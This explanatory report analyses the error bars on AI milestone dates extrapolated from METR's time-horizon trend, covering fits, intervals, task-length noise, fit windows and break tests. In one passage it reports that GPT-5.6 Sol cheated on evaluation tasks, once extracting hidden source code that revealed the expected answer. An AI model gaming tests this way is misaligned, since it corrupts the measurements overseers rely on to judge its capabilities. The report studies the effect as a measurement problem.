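# Error bars on AI milestone dates extrapolated from a trend

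## What a forecast date read off a trend is made of

To forecast by trend extrapolation, an analyst fits a curve to past measurements and extends it beyond the last one. People who study progress in artificial intelligence (AI) often use this method because several quantities they track have grown exponentially for years. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) cites an early example, in which the computing power used to train AI systems doubled about every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018.

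Analysts usually extend such a curve to estimate the date when it will reach a milestone, meaning some level that matters. A date alone doesn't show how far off it could be, and readers can't work that out without knowing how it was calculated. The calculation is short and has few inputs, but each can be wrong in its own way.

### Straight lines and doublings

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor over equal periods of time. For example, a quantity that starts at 5 and doubles every year goes to 10, 20, 40 and 80. These points curve upward on an ordinary axis but form a straight line on a logarithmic one. Equal distances on a logarithmic axis represent equal ratios, so the step from 5 to 10 is as tall as the step from 40 to 80.

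The algebra is no harder. Write L₀ for the starting level, which is the value of the trend at the date from which the extrapolation begins, and D for the doubling time, the time in which the measured quantity doubles. After a time t the trend stands at

L(t) = L₀ × 2^(t/D)

and taking base-2 logarithms of both sides gives

log₂ L(t) = log₂ L₀ + t/D

which is a straight line with slope 1/D. To find when the line reaches the milestone level M, the value of the measured quantity that stands for the milestone, set L(t) equal to M and solve for t. The answer is D × log₂(M/L₀). The logarithm in it is the number of doublings to go. Add the starting date and the result is the crossover date, the date at which the extrapolated trend reaches the milestone level:

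crossover date = starting date + doubling time × log₂(milestone level / starting level)

The formula uses only the ratio of the two levels, so the units cancel as long as both levels use the same ones. Because the formula takes the logarithm of that ratio, the date is also fairly insensitive to the exact milestone level. Doubling the milestone level adds one doubling time to the date, whether the original milestone was two doublings away or twenty.

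### METR's time horizon

The best documented trend of this kind comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI systems can do. It tracks the time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes with a stated probability, 50% unless another is given. To measure it, METR assembled a suite of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and paid skilled professionals to do them against the clock. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful human times or, where METR has no such time, an estimate. Each AI system then attempts each task several times, and METR scores every attempt as a pass or a fail. Short tasks mostly end in passes and long ones mostly in failures, and METR fits a smooth curve to that decline:

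probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, and h and β are numbers that METR fits separately for each system. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction is one half for any β, so h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the curve passes 50%.

A horizon of five hours describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the system works alone. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The hours also apply to only one kind of work, since METR's tasks are self-contained, well specified and open to automatic scoring. In a note that METR (2026) published in January, one of the original paper's main authors put horizons for visual computer use at 40 to 100 times lower than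 those for software and research tasks.

METR plots each system's horizon against its release date. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so a straight line indicates exponential progress (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR fits this line by ordinary least squares, with the logarithm of the horizon as the outcome and the release date as the predictor, and calculates the doubling time from the slope.

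Kwa and colleagues chose one working month as the milestone, which they count as 167 hours because people do not work around the clock. They gave two reasons. First, Ngo had earlier argued that an AI able to outdo most knowledgeable people given a month for a task would surpass humans at writing large applications or founding startups. Second, new employees begin to finish their onboarding and produce value after roughly a month, so a system with that horizon might learn context on the job as a person does. Both reasons are judgements about what a 167-hour horizon would mean, while the extrapolation gives only the date on which the horizon on METR's scale reaches 167 hours.

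### The running example

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025. METR's January 2026 table lists the model's time horizon as 320 minutes and the doubling time for models released since 2023 as 130.8 days. Everything derived from these two figures is this report's own arithmetic.

The milestone of 167 hours is 10,020 minutes, which is 31.3 times the starting level. Reaching it takes 4.97 doublings, the base-2 logarithm of 31.3. At 130.8 days per doubling, that takes 650 days, and 650 days after 24 November 2025 is 5 September 2027.

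| Doublings since the start | Time horizon on the trend | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3 hours | 24 November 2025 |
| 1 | 10.7 hours | 4 April 2026 |
| 2 | 21.3 hours | 13 August 2026 |
| 3 | 42.7 hours | 21 December 2026 |
| 4 | 85.3 hours | 1 May 2027 |
| 4.97 | 167 hours | 5 September 2027 |

That date depends on several choices. The example starts from Opus 4.5's own measured horizon, but a forecaster could instead start from the fitted line's value on the same day. The example also uses a line fitted to many models. A line through only GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and which has a horizon of 3.5 minutes in the same table, and Opus 4.5 has a doubling time of about 151 days. That would move the crossover date to mid-December 2027. A regression on all the models is better than a line through two, but the comparison shows how much the date depends on how a forecaster handles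 the same few measurements.

The forecast date also depends on the success probability required. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% were four to six times shorter than at 50%, with almost the same doubling time (204 days against 207). If that ratio held for Opus 4.5, a forecaster who wanted the month-long tasks done with 80% reliability would have to wait another 2 to 2.6 doublings, or roughly nine to eleven months.

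A subtler assumption is that every doubling is equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. He found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks hardly get harder for AI systems as they get longer. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The running example starts well above that range, but its doubling time of 130.8 days comes partly from models whose horizons were still within it, which is some reason to suspect that 130.8 days is too short for the doublings still to come. METR's suite at the time also had no task longer than 30 hours, so the last two and a half doublings, from 30 hours to 167, are outside the evidence.

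The example illustrates the method and should not be used as a current forecast. METR's table predates a correction of 3 March 2026. METR (2026) explained later that month that a penalty term in the fitting procedure had made the success curves too shallow, and that removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. If Opus 4.5's horizon fell by the full 20% and the doubling time stayed the same, the starting level would be 256 minutes and the crossover date would be 42 days later. Newer measurements suggest an earlier crossover date. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at just under 12 hours, when the line in the example had reached only about 8 hours, though METR's estimate is very rough. In November 2026 METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added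 tasks far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Two kinds of interval

Forecasters often put a range around a date like 5 September 2027 without saying what kind of range it is. A confidence interval is a range for an estimated quantity, such as the doubling time, and reflects limited data. If METR could repeat its study many times on fresh samples of tasks and compute a 95% confidence interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true value. A prediction interval is a range for a future outcome, so it must also cover noise and change still to come. A commuter who has timed several hundred trips may know the average to within a minute, but tomorrow's trip can still take a quarter of an hour longer than average, and timing more trips will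 not reduce that variation.

METR computes its confidence intervals with the bootstrap. The analyst randomly draws a new sample of the same size from the original data, with replacement, so some items appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst then repeats the whole calculation on the new sample. After thousands of rounds, the range containing the middle 95% of the results is the 95% confidence interval.

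METR resamples families of similar tasks, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task. The resulting interval reflects chance differences in which tasks ended up in the suite and how the attempts went. It cannot account for a change in the trend next year, because the resampling uses only past data.

Kwa and colleagues perturbed their data 10,000 times for each source of noise, recorded the date at which each perturbed trend reached 167 hours, and arrived at an 80% interval about two years wide, centred on mid-2029. In the chart's caption, they warn that this interval leaves out future changes in the trend and doubts about whether the tasks resemble real work, which "are responsible for the majority of our uncertainty". The interval is therefore a confidence interval for when the extended trend line crosses 167 hours, and a prediction interval for the actual event has to be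 wider. As a small illustration, the running example's date of September 2027 falls before the interval's lower end of mid-2028, mainly because it uses the faster growth since 2023, while the paper's central forecast uses the whole period since 2019. Kwa and colleagues had noted that the recent trend, if it lasted, would bring the date forward.

### Where the date can go wrong

The first source of error is the starting level, from which the whole trend is extrapolated. METR's measurement of any one model's horizon is rough, often by a factor of two in either direction. The second is the doubling time, which depends on which tasks and which years of data go into the fit. Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the doubling time than in any single horizon, because a suite that happens to contain easy tasks raises all models' horizons together and leaves the slope about the same. But an error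 in the doubling time affects the forecast date more, because the formula multiplies it by the number of doublings remaining.

Even if a forecaster had both numbers exactly right, future shocks could speed up or slow down growth before the crossover date. Kwa and colleagues expect that training AI systems to act as agents, and eventually automating AI research, would more likely speed up the trend. They think the scaling of computing power could slow it.

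The last error concerns the shape of the curve. METR fits an exponential because it matched the horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did on data up to March 2025, but that doesn't show the growth will stay exponential. The METR author who wrote the January note thinks there is a good argument that time horizons will at some point grow superexponentially, meaning that the doubling time will shorten as they grow. If that happens, the crossover formula no longer applies. A bootstrap can estimate the errors in the starting level and the doubling time, because both come from data METR already has. To estimate the errors from shocks and from the shape of the curve, a forecaster needs other evidence, such as how far other trends ended up from people's extrapolations.

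## How uncertain the starting level is

In December 2025, METR estimated the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR's January 2026 note on the limits of the method acknowledged having no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours. Later that month, METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and measured the model again. The new estimate was 5 hours 20 minutes, only 11% higher, but the interval narrowed to between 2 hours 50 minutes and 12 hours 9 minutes.

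### From hours to doublings

The crossover formula uses the logarithm of the starting level, so a forecaster needs the interval in doublings. The interval extends log₂(upper end/estimate) doublings above the estimate and log₂(estimate/lower end) doublings below it. On the enlarged suite, that is 1.19 doublings above (729/320 = 2.28) and 0.91 below (320/170 = 1.88). The old interval reached 2.08 doublings above its estimate and 1.41 below. These and all later conversions into doublings and days are this report's own arithmetic on the published figures.

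At the running example's 130.8 days per doubling, the new interval alone spreads the crossover date over 275 days, from 3 April 2027 if the horizon was really 729 minutes to 2 January 2028 if it was 170. The old interval would have spread it over 457 days. Dividing the full width of a 95% interval by 3.92 gives a rough standard error, which is 0.54 doublings on the enlarged suite and 0.89 on the old one. This method assumes that the two sides of the interval are equally long.

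The table compares several systems, including o3 and GPT-5, two OpenAI models from 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the interval for Claude Opus 4.6.

| System | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Doublings below | Doublings above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| o3 | 121 min | 74 to 201 min | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5 | 214 min | 117 to 480 min | 0.9 | 1.2 |
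| Claude Opus 4.5, old suite | 289 min | 109 to 1,225 min | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, enlarged suite | 320 min | 170 to 729 min | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h | 1.2 | 2.5 |

The upper side of the interval grows as systems approach the longest tasks in the suite. METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than the point where success falls to 50% to locate that point, and long tasks are scarce. The old suite had 14 tasks of eight hours or more and the enlarged one has 31, which is why the interval for Opus 4.5 shrank. But METR has timed humans on only 5 of those 31 tasks and relies on estimates for the others.

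The intervals mainly reflect uncertainty about which tasks happened to end up in the suite. Rerunning the same tasks changes the estimates less. When METR moved to new testing software, it ran five models on the old tasks under both systems. The estimate for Opus 4.5 went from 289 minutes to 270, and the one for Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 122 to 164. Some estimates moved further when the tasks changed. On the enlarged suite, GPT-5 rose by 55%, and the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, just below the old interval's lower end of 4.0. It was the only one of the seven models with both values listed by METR whose new estimate fell outside its old interval. One case proves little, but the two suites share most of their tasks, so such misses should have been rarer than the one in twenty expected with a 95% interval.

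### Errors inside and outside the interval

In March 2026 METR published a breakdown of the errors by source. The largest comes from the sampling of tasks. There are about 230 tasks, ranging in length from one second to more than 20 hours. They also differ in topic and messiness, so the estimate depends heavily on which kinds of task happen to be common at a given length. This error alone often accounts for a factor of two in either direction, and the published intervals already include it.

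The error bars don't include uncertainty about the choice of success curve. METR's logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but AI systems occasionally fail them. If a system passes only 90% of tasks on which a steep curve predicts 99.9%, the fit flattens the whole curve to accommodate the failures, and a flatter curve drops to 50% at a longer task length. When METR changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was now strictly better. Other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%, or 0.6 doublings.

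A further check excluded the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, because a developer could have trained on them. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop came from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research tasks. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one of them, which Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks, and METR suspects that the result shows how much a few tasks can matter. That seems right, so the drop of 0.74 doublings is an example of the sampling error, not a separate source of error.

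In the March analysis, the least certain factor was noise in the task lengths. About 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and about 80% of METR's estimates for tasks with no human time fall within a factor of 4. This noise probably makes the listed lengths of the longest tasks too high on average, along with the horizons of the systems that pass them. A task listed at 20 hours is more likely to be a shorter task with an inflated figure than a longer task with a deflated one, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated.

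METR tried to estimate the effect of noise in the task lengths with SIMEX ("simulate and extrapolate"). This method adds increasing amounts of extra noise to the task lengths, refits the horizon each time, and extrapolates the trend backwards to estimate the horizon with no noise. For Opus 4.6, the estimate was 7 hours 38 minutes, a 36% reduction. Also restricting the analysis to private tasks lowered it to 5 hours 20 minutes, which is at the lower end of the published interval. For frontier models, METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. A cruder test, which capped every task at eight hours, lowered recent horizons by only 10 to 15%.

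The penalty term that METR removed that month had changed horizon estimates by up to 20%, or 0.3 doublings, raising them for strong systems and lowering them for weak ones. METR has corrected the mistake, so error bars no longer need to account for it, but it shows that bootstrapping could not reveal a flaw in the model being refitted. Most of the alternatives METR tried give horizons within the published intervals, but they mostly lower the estimates. For a recent system, it is therefore reasonable to treat the interval as roughly the right width and its middle as probably somewhat high.

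### Errors that shift every level

Some choices shift all the horizons in the same direction without making any of them look less precise. The January note on limitations lists several. Averaging the human times with the arithmetic mean instead of the geometric mean would make the estimated task lengths about 25% longer. Timing top engineers would make them shorter, because top engineers would be faster than the professionals METR timed. METR also ignores failed human attempts, although a person giving up after six hours is some evidence that the task takes longer than that.

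ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the human times in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and separated the two kinds of error. Treating those times as uncertain widened the intervals on the horizons by 14%. If that percentage applies to the width in doublings, it adds about 38 days to the running example's 275. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would have a much larger effect, moving every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings. Counting failed attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47%. METR's noise correction suggests a cut of roughly 30%, so the two might nearly cancel, though nobody has fitted both at once. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variant, because an error that all systems share doesn't change the slope.

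Independent random errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so a small one adds little to a large one. For a shift caused by a choice of convention, it is better to calculate the date under each convention and report both than to include the shift in that sum. Whether the shift matters depends on how the milestone is defined. If the milestone is 167 hours on METR's scale, the conventions are part of the definition and the date doesn't change. If it is a month of work as a particular employer would count it, the starting level has to be on that employer's scale too.

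The gap between those scales can be very large. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares data on AI use inside companies with METR-style horizons inferred from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. At 80% success, the inferred horizons are 33 times as long as the tasks AI completes inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. A factor of 33 is five doublings, or nearly two years at 130.8 days each. Part of the gap may come from differences in how task length is measured, since an expert who knows the project works much faster than METR's newcomers. Naam also finds that the gap is growing, which would affect the slope of the trend as well as the starting level.

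### Equal multiples and equal progress

Counting in doublings treats them all as equal progress, the assumption that Fithian and his co-author Drew Nguyen dropped in their October 2026 reanalysis. They used item-response theory, the statistics behind standardised exams, which estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test-takers from the same set of answers. A simple version of their model is

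log-odds of success = α − β × f(log₂ t)

where t is the human time for the task, α is the ability of the AI system, and β is a steepness that all the systems share. The function f converts human time into difficulty for AI. METR's method in effect makes f a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a monotone spline, a smooth curve made of joined cubic pieces that can level off but never fall, and let the data determine its shape.

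The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Tasks in the flat stretch differ in difficulty, but human time predicts the differences poorly. A system with a 15-minute horizon therefore does little better than one with a 4-minute horizon at any task length, even though METR's chart shows almost two doublings between them. To check that the spline wasn't fitting noise, the 79 task families were divided into five groups, and each group was predicted from the other four. The spline models were more accurate than the straight-line version on all 12 measures, mostly because they predicted better for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of their horizon estimates for those systems fall outside METR's 95% intervals.

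The old and new estimates are nearly the same for the strongest systems, so the starting level of a forecast made today barely changes. The findings matter more for the older points that set the slope, but even there the effect is limited. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their ability scores α to METR's axis, the scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). The straight-line method seems to track general ability on this suite quite well, even where it gets the strictly defined time horizon wrong.

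That still doesn't mean that equal steps in ability are equal amounts of improvement. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that no existing measure of AI has equal units the way a thermometer does. A forecast of when METR's number will reach 167 hours doesn't need equal units, but it does depend on f keeping the same slope beyond the suite's 30-hour limit. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that it will. If f were flat again there, horizons could grow quickly with little gain in ability, and if it were steeper, they would grow more slowly.

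### Readings at the ceiling

When a system passes most of the longest tasks, the results show that its horizon isn't short, but there are too few failures to establish how long it is. The upper end of the interval then depends mostly on the shape of the fitted curve. METR added Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, to its results page on 8 May 2026 and warned there that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its task suite. It gave the model's horizon as "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

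Seven weeks later, the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended even more on a scoring decision. METR (2026) caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. If METR scores the cheating attempts as failures, which is its standard practice, the horizon is 11.3 hours (interval 5 to 40). If it discards them, several informative long tasks have no data left, and the estimate is 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400). The upper end of that interval is more than five working years. If METR counts the attempts as successes, the estimate passes 270 hours. The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is 4.6 doublings, almost as many as the running example needs to go from its starting level to a working month.

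METR considers none of these figures robust. It relied partly on other benchmarks and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. That is sensible for a safety assessment, but a forecaster who uses the trend to choose among the figures can't then count the chosen figure as evidence for the trend.

It is safer to treat a measurement at the ceiling as a lower bound. A horizon of at least 16 hours is at most 3.4 doublings from 167 hours, or 443 days at the example's pace. Since the 16 hours are themselves uncertain, a cautious forecaster would use the interval's lower end of 8.5 hours, which leaves at most 4.3 doublings, or 562 days. For the given doubling time, each figure sets a latest date but no earliest date. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the natural lower bound is 5 hours, the lower end of the interval under standard scoring,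 because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly.

A fit should treat lower bounds differently from point estimates. If a system's horizon is known only to be at least 16 hours, ordinary least squares would still penalise a line that passes through 30 hours, as if 16 were the measured value. A censored regression, such as the Tobit model, instead uses the probability that the true horizon lies above the bound. If an analyst entered several strong systems at exactly 16 hours, the chart would show a plateau caused entirely by the task suite's limit.

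Other suites besides METR's have this problem. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored close to the top of a suite that measures what models can do without writing out their reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) therefore gives a rough range for the model's time horizon of 8 minutes to an hour, almost three doublings, with a likely range of 15 to 40 minutes.

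METR has since raised its ceiling with the longer tasks in the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues. The update also includes more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities continue to improve exponentially, according to Newsroom America. The lengths of the new long tasks are estimates, though, so noise in task lengths remains a concern even where the ceiling no longer is. Some forecasters infer horizons from other scores instead. Naam reports that Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal capability index to estimate a horizon of 30 to 40 hours for the best available models. This method avoids the ceiling by assuming that the relation between the index and the horizon still holds above it.

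### The latest system or the fitted line

A forecaster still has to choose whether to start from the estimate for the latest system, as in the running example, or from the fitted line.

Cotra's January 2026 forecast started from Opus 4.5, the latest system, which had a time horizon of about five hours. At slightly less than two doublings a year, the best horizon would reach somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. She raised her median to 24 hours in case the trend had sped up. The published interval for Opus 4.5 at the time extended past 20 hours, so the unadjusted forecast for December was within the uncertainty about the horizon AI had already reached. Opus 4.6 arrived within weeks with a horizon of about 12 hours, and by early March she considered her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative.

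The fitted line averages out some of this noise. METR's comparison of its two suites lists enlarged-suite horizons for seven models: two versions of GPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. An ordinary least-squares line fitted for this report to those horizons and the models' release dates has a doubling time of 138 days. On Opus 4.5's release date, the line is at 297 minutes and the model's measured horizon is 320, a difference equal to two weeks of growth at that rate. Based on the scatter around the line, the fitted level has a standard error of 0.33 doublings, compared with 0.54 for the model's own measurement. Neither standard error includes errors that all the models share.

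The choice of starting level matters more for Opus 4.6. The same line gives 7.1 hours on the model's release date, while its measured value is 12 hours, three quarters of a doubling higher. Starting from 12 hours would move the crossover date more than three months earlier. But when METR used only private tasks, it measured 7 hours 11 minutes, almost exactly on the line. The match is partly luck, since the line uses values from before the March correction, but it shows that a few tasks could account for the whole gap.

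The line's drawback is that it reacts slowly. If growth has sped up, a straight line through several years of data will run below the newest systems, and a forecaster who starts from it will predict dates that are too late. The 2026 readings don't settle whether growth has sped up. Mythos Preview measured at least 16 hours, above the line's value of 11.3 hours when METR added the model to its page. GPT-5.6 Sol measured 11.3 hours under standard scoring, below the line's value of 14.5 hours in late June.

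A forecaster can also combine the line's value with the model's own reading, weighting each by the inverse of its squared standard error. For Opus 4.6, the reading would get about 14% of the weight and would move the starting level only a tenth of a doubling above the line. This calculation assumes the trend hasn't bent, so it can't be used as evidence that the trend hasn't bent. The line is still the better default. The January note similarly treats METR's long-run slope and its extrapolation as more important than the exact horizon of any one model. Several consecutive readings above the line, from tasks well below the ceiling, would be a good reason to refit it over a shorter period, but a single high reading is well within measurement error.

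## How uncertain the doubling time is

The fitted line supplies both a steadier starting level and the doubling time, and an error in the doubling time shifts the milestone date more. In one example, Kwa and colleagues start from OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model with a horizon of 39 minutes. At 218 days per doubling, the trend reaches one working month about 4.8 years after o1's release. That date would be 0.6 years later if o1's true horizon were half as long, but 4.8 years later if the doubling time were twice as long.

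### From a slope to a doubling time

Ordinary least squares, the method METR uses for its trend line, picks the straight line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. If the levels are in base-2 logarithms, the slope b of that line is the growth rate in doublings per day, so the doubling time is 1/b. The standard error of the slope is

SE(b) = s / √Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

where xᵢ is the release date of system i, x̄ is the average release date, and s is the typical scatter of the points around the line, in doublings. (To get s, divide the sum of the squared distances by the number of systems minus two and take the square root.) The sum under the root grows in proportion to the number of systems, but with the square of the spread of their dates. An analyst would therefore need four times as many systems to halve the standard error, but only twice the span of dates or half the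 scatter.

The previous section's line, fitted to seven horizons on METR's enlarged suite, is used here as an example. It rises by 2.65 doublings a year, or one every 138 days. The scatter around it is 0.60 doublings, and the standard error of the slope is 0.25 doublings a year, or about 9%. With only seven systems, a 95% interval extends 2.57 standard errors to each side instead of the usual 1.96, so the interval for the growth rate is 2.02 to 3.28 doublings a year. All regressions, conversions and dates here are this report's own calculations from published figures.

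Without the two versions of GPT-4, five models remain, all from 2025. They lie closer to their own line, with a scatter of only 0.31 doublings, but they span 273 days instead of 986, which makes the slope less certain. Its standard error doubles to 0.53 doublings a year. The estimated doubling time is 118 days, with an interval from 76 to 257.

This formula treats each system's distance from the line as an independent draw, so it covers chance in which systems developers released and how each one scored. METR's main bootstrap instead keeps the list of systems fixed and resamples the tasks and the attempts. Kwa and colleagues resampled the systems separately, in their sensitivity analysis of the date for one-month AI.

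### Why the interval comes out uneven

In the seven-model fit, the interval for the growth rate extends 0.63 doublings a year to each side of the estimate, from 2.02 to 3.28. The doubling time is the reciprocal of the growth rate, so its interval, 111 to 181 days, isn't symmetric. It extends 27 days below the estimate and 43 days above it. The asymmetry grows with the uncertainty. For the five models from 2025, the interval extends 42 days below the estimate and 139 days above it.

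*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of how well AI systems choose and interpret machine-learning experiments, gives a much more extreme case. Its main score is a compute multiplier. A system with a multiplier of 2 matches the best human expert's result with half the computing time. Between 2023 and December 2025, this multiplier doubled every 14.0 months, with a 95% interval from 6.6 to 54 months. The upper end of the interval is more than five times as far from the estimate as the lower end.

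In doublings a year, the same estimate is 0.86, with an interval from 0.22 to 1.82, which now extends further on the fast side. The 54-month doubling time corresponds to the low end, 0.22, which is not far from the estimate. If the interval had reached zero, the doubling time would have had no upper limit. At growth rates below zero, the multiplier would shrink and never reach a higher milestone. It is therefore safer to calculate standard errors and averages on the growth rate and convert to a doubling time at the end, because a few bootstrap samples with nearly flat slopes can make the average doubling time meaningless.

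A published interval can also extend further towards short doubling times than long ones. Kwa and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the time horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240. The interval extends 41 days below the estimate and 33 above it. A bootstrap doesn't assume that the error in the slope is symmetric, and here the samples of tasks that steepened the line moved it further than the ones that flattened it. The interval is 74 days wide, which adds up to just over a year over the running example's 4.97 doublings.

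### Errors that cancel and errors that tilt the line

METR's error bars on a single horizon cover about a factor of two in each direction, but those on the 2025 doubling time cover only about 19%. Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the doubling time because an unusually easy or hard task suite shifts all the horizons in the same direction. Systems tend to succeed on the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73 between two systems' results.

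The argument holds only if the error is about the same size, in doublings, for weak and strong systems. Suppose instead that METR increasingly overstates the lengths of longer tasks, so that each true doubling in length appears as 1.1 doublings. Horizons are measured in task length, so the trend's slope would be 10% too steep and the estimated doubling time 9% too short. Resampling the same tasks would not reveal this, because every sample would contain the same overstated lengths.

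METR argues in its January note on limitations that such errors hardly matter, because task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000. This is right for the full period. The horizon grew from about 2 seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which is 13.2 doublings. If inflated task lengths had doubled Opus 4.5's measured horizon without affecting GPT-2's, the true growth would be 12.2 doublings, and the doubling time would be 8% longer.

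The same error distorts the estimated doubling time far more over a short period. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Opus 4.5 in November, the horizon rose from 60 minutes to 320, or 2.4 doublings at 113 days each. If one of those doublings came from inflated task lengths, the true doubling time was 193 days, almost exactly the long-run rate, and there was no acceleration. The note credits this worry to Tom Cunningham, a colleague at METR, who pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no timed human baselines. Fithian and his co-author say that only 29% of tasks in the whole suite lack usable human times. METR's correction for noise also suggests that the longest tasks have inflated lengths, so this error would probably make recent growth look too fast.

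When METR changed its task suite in January 2026, the measured horizons of both GPT-4 versions fell and those of recent models rose, so the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR attributes the change to the new tasks having a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The two GPT-4 readings strongly affect the fit because they lie so far from the average date. In the seven-model fit, they account for 68% of the sum under the root. Restoring only their old horizons lengthens the doubling time from 138 days to 163, which would move the running example's date by four months.

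### The fit window

The analyst chooses the span of dates to fit, though it has been treated as given so far. For METR's series, this choice moves the extrapolated date more than any other. METR's January 2026 note gives doubling times for three fit windows, on both the old suite and the enlarged one. The crossover dates in the table all start from Opus 4.5's time horizon of 320 minutes on 24 November 2025 and use the enlarged suite's doubling times.

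| Fit window | Old suite | Enlarged suite | Crossover date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 days (162 to 223) | 196.5 days | 27 July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 days (129 to 211) | 130.8 days (107 to 161) | 5 September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 7 February 2027 |

METR didn't remeasure GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so the doubling time of 196.5 days is based on their old time horizons and new ones for later models.

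The earliest and latest dates from the three windows are 536 days apart, almost 18 months. The 95% interval for the middle window, which starts in 2023, is half as wide. A doubling time of 107 days gives 10 May 2027, and one of 161 days gives 2 February 2028, which is 268 days later. The dates from the other two windows both fall outside this interval, so a forecaster who publishes only the interval leaves out the larger part of the uncertainty.

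Projections from different windows diverge greatly over longer periods. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, extended the 2019–2025 trend in 80% horizons, at about seven months per doubling, and projected that AI in 2030 would be roughly 200 times as capable as GPT-5. A factor of 200 is 7.6 doublings. A doubling time of 130.8 days would give more than 12 doublings in the same period, a factor of over 5,000.

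It takes many months of new measurements to tell which doubling time is right. The trend lines fitted to data since 2023 and since 2024 take 275 days to diverge by one doubling, and a single measured horizon is uncertain by about a doubling in each direction. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, extrapolating from Opus 4.5 with the three doubling times gave horizons of 9.5, 12.8 and 19.4 hours. All three are within the interval around METR's measurement.

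### Testing for a break

A short window makes sense if the growth rate really changed. The standard check is the Chow test, named after the economist Gregory Chow. The analyst fits one line to all the data, then separate lines to the data before and after a proposed date, and compares how well they fit. Two lines have two more adjustable numbers than one, so they always fit at least as well, and the question is whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce:

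F = [(RSS₁ − RSS₂) / 2] / [RSS₂ / (n − 4)]

RSS₁ is the sum of squared distances from the single line, RSS₂ is the same sum for the pair of lines, and n is the number of systems. With 17 systems, F has to exceed 3.8 to be significant at the 5% level. With seven, it has to exceed 9.6, because two lines can pass close to seven points even when the trend hasn't changed. The test therefore detects only very large breaks in small samples.

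Those thresholds also assume that the analyst chose the break date before seeing the data. Someone who notices a bend in the chart and tests for a break there has in effect tried every date and kept the best one. To allow for this, Jaffe and Sherburn compute F at each release date that leaves at least three systems on either side and keep the largest value. They then repeat the search on 3,000 artificial series that follow a single line with randomly reshuffled scatter, to see how large that value would be by chance.

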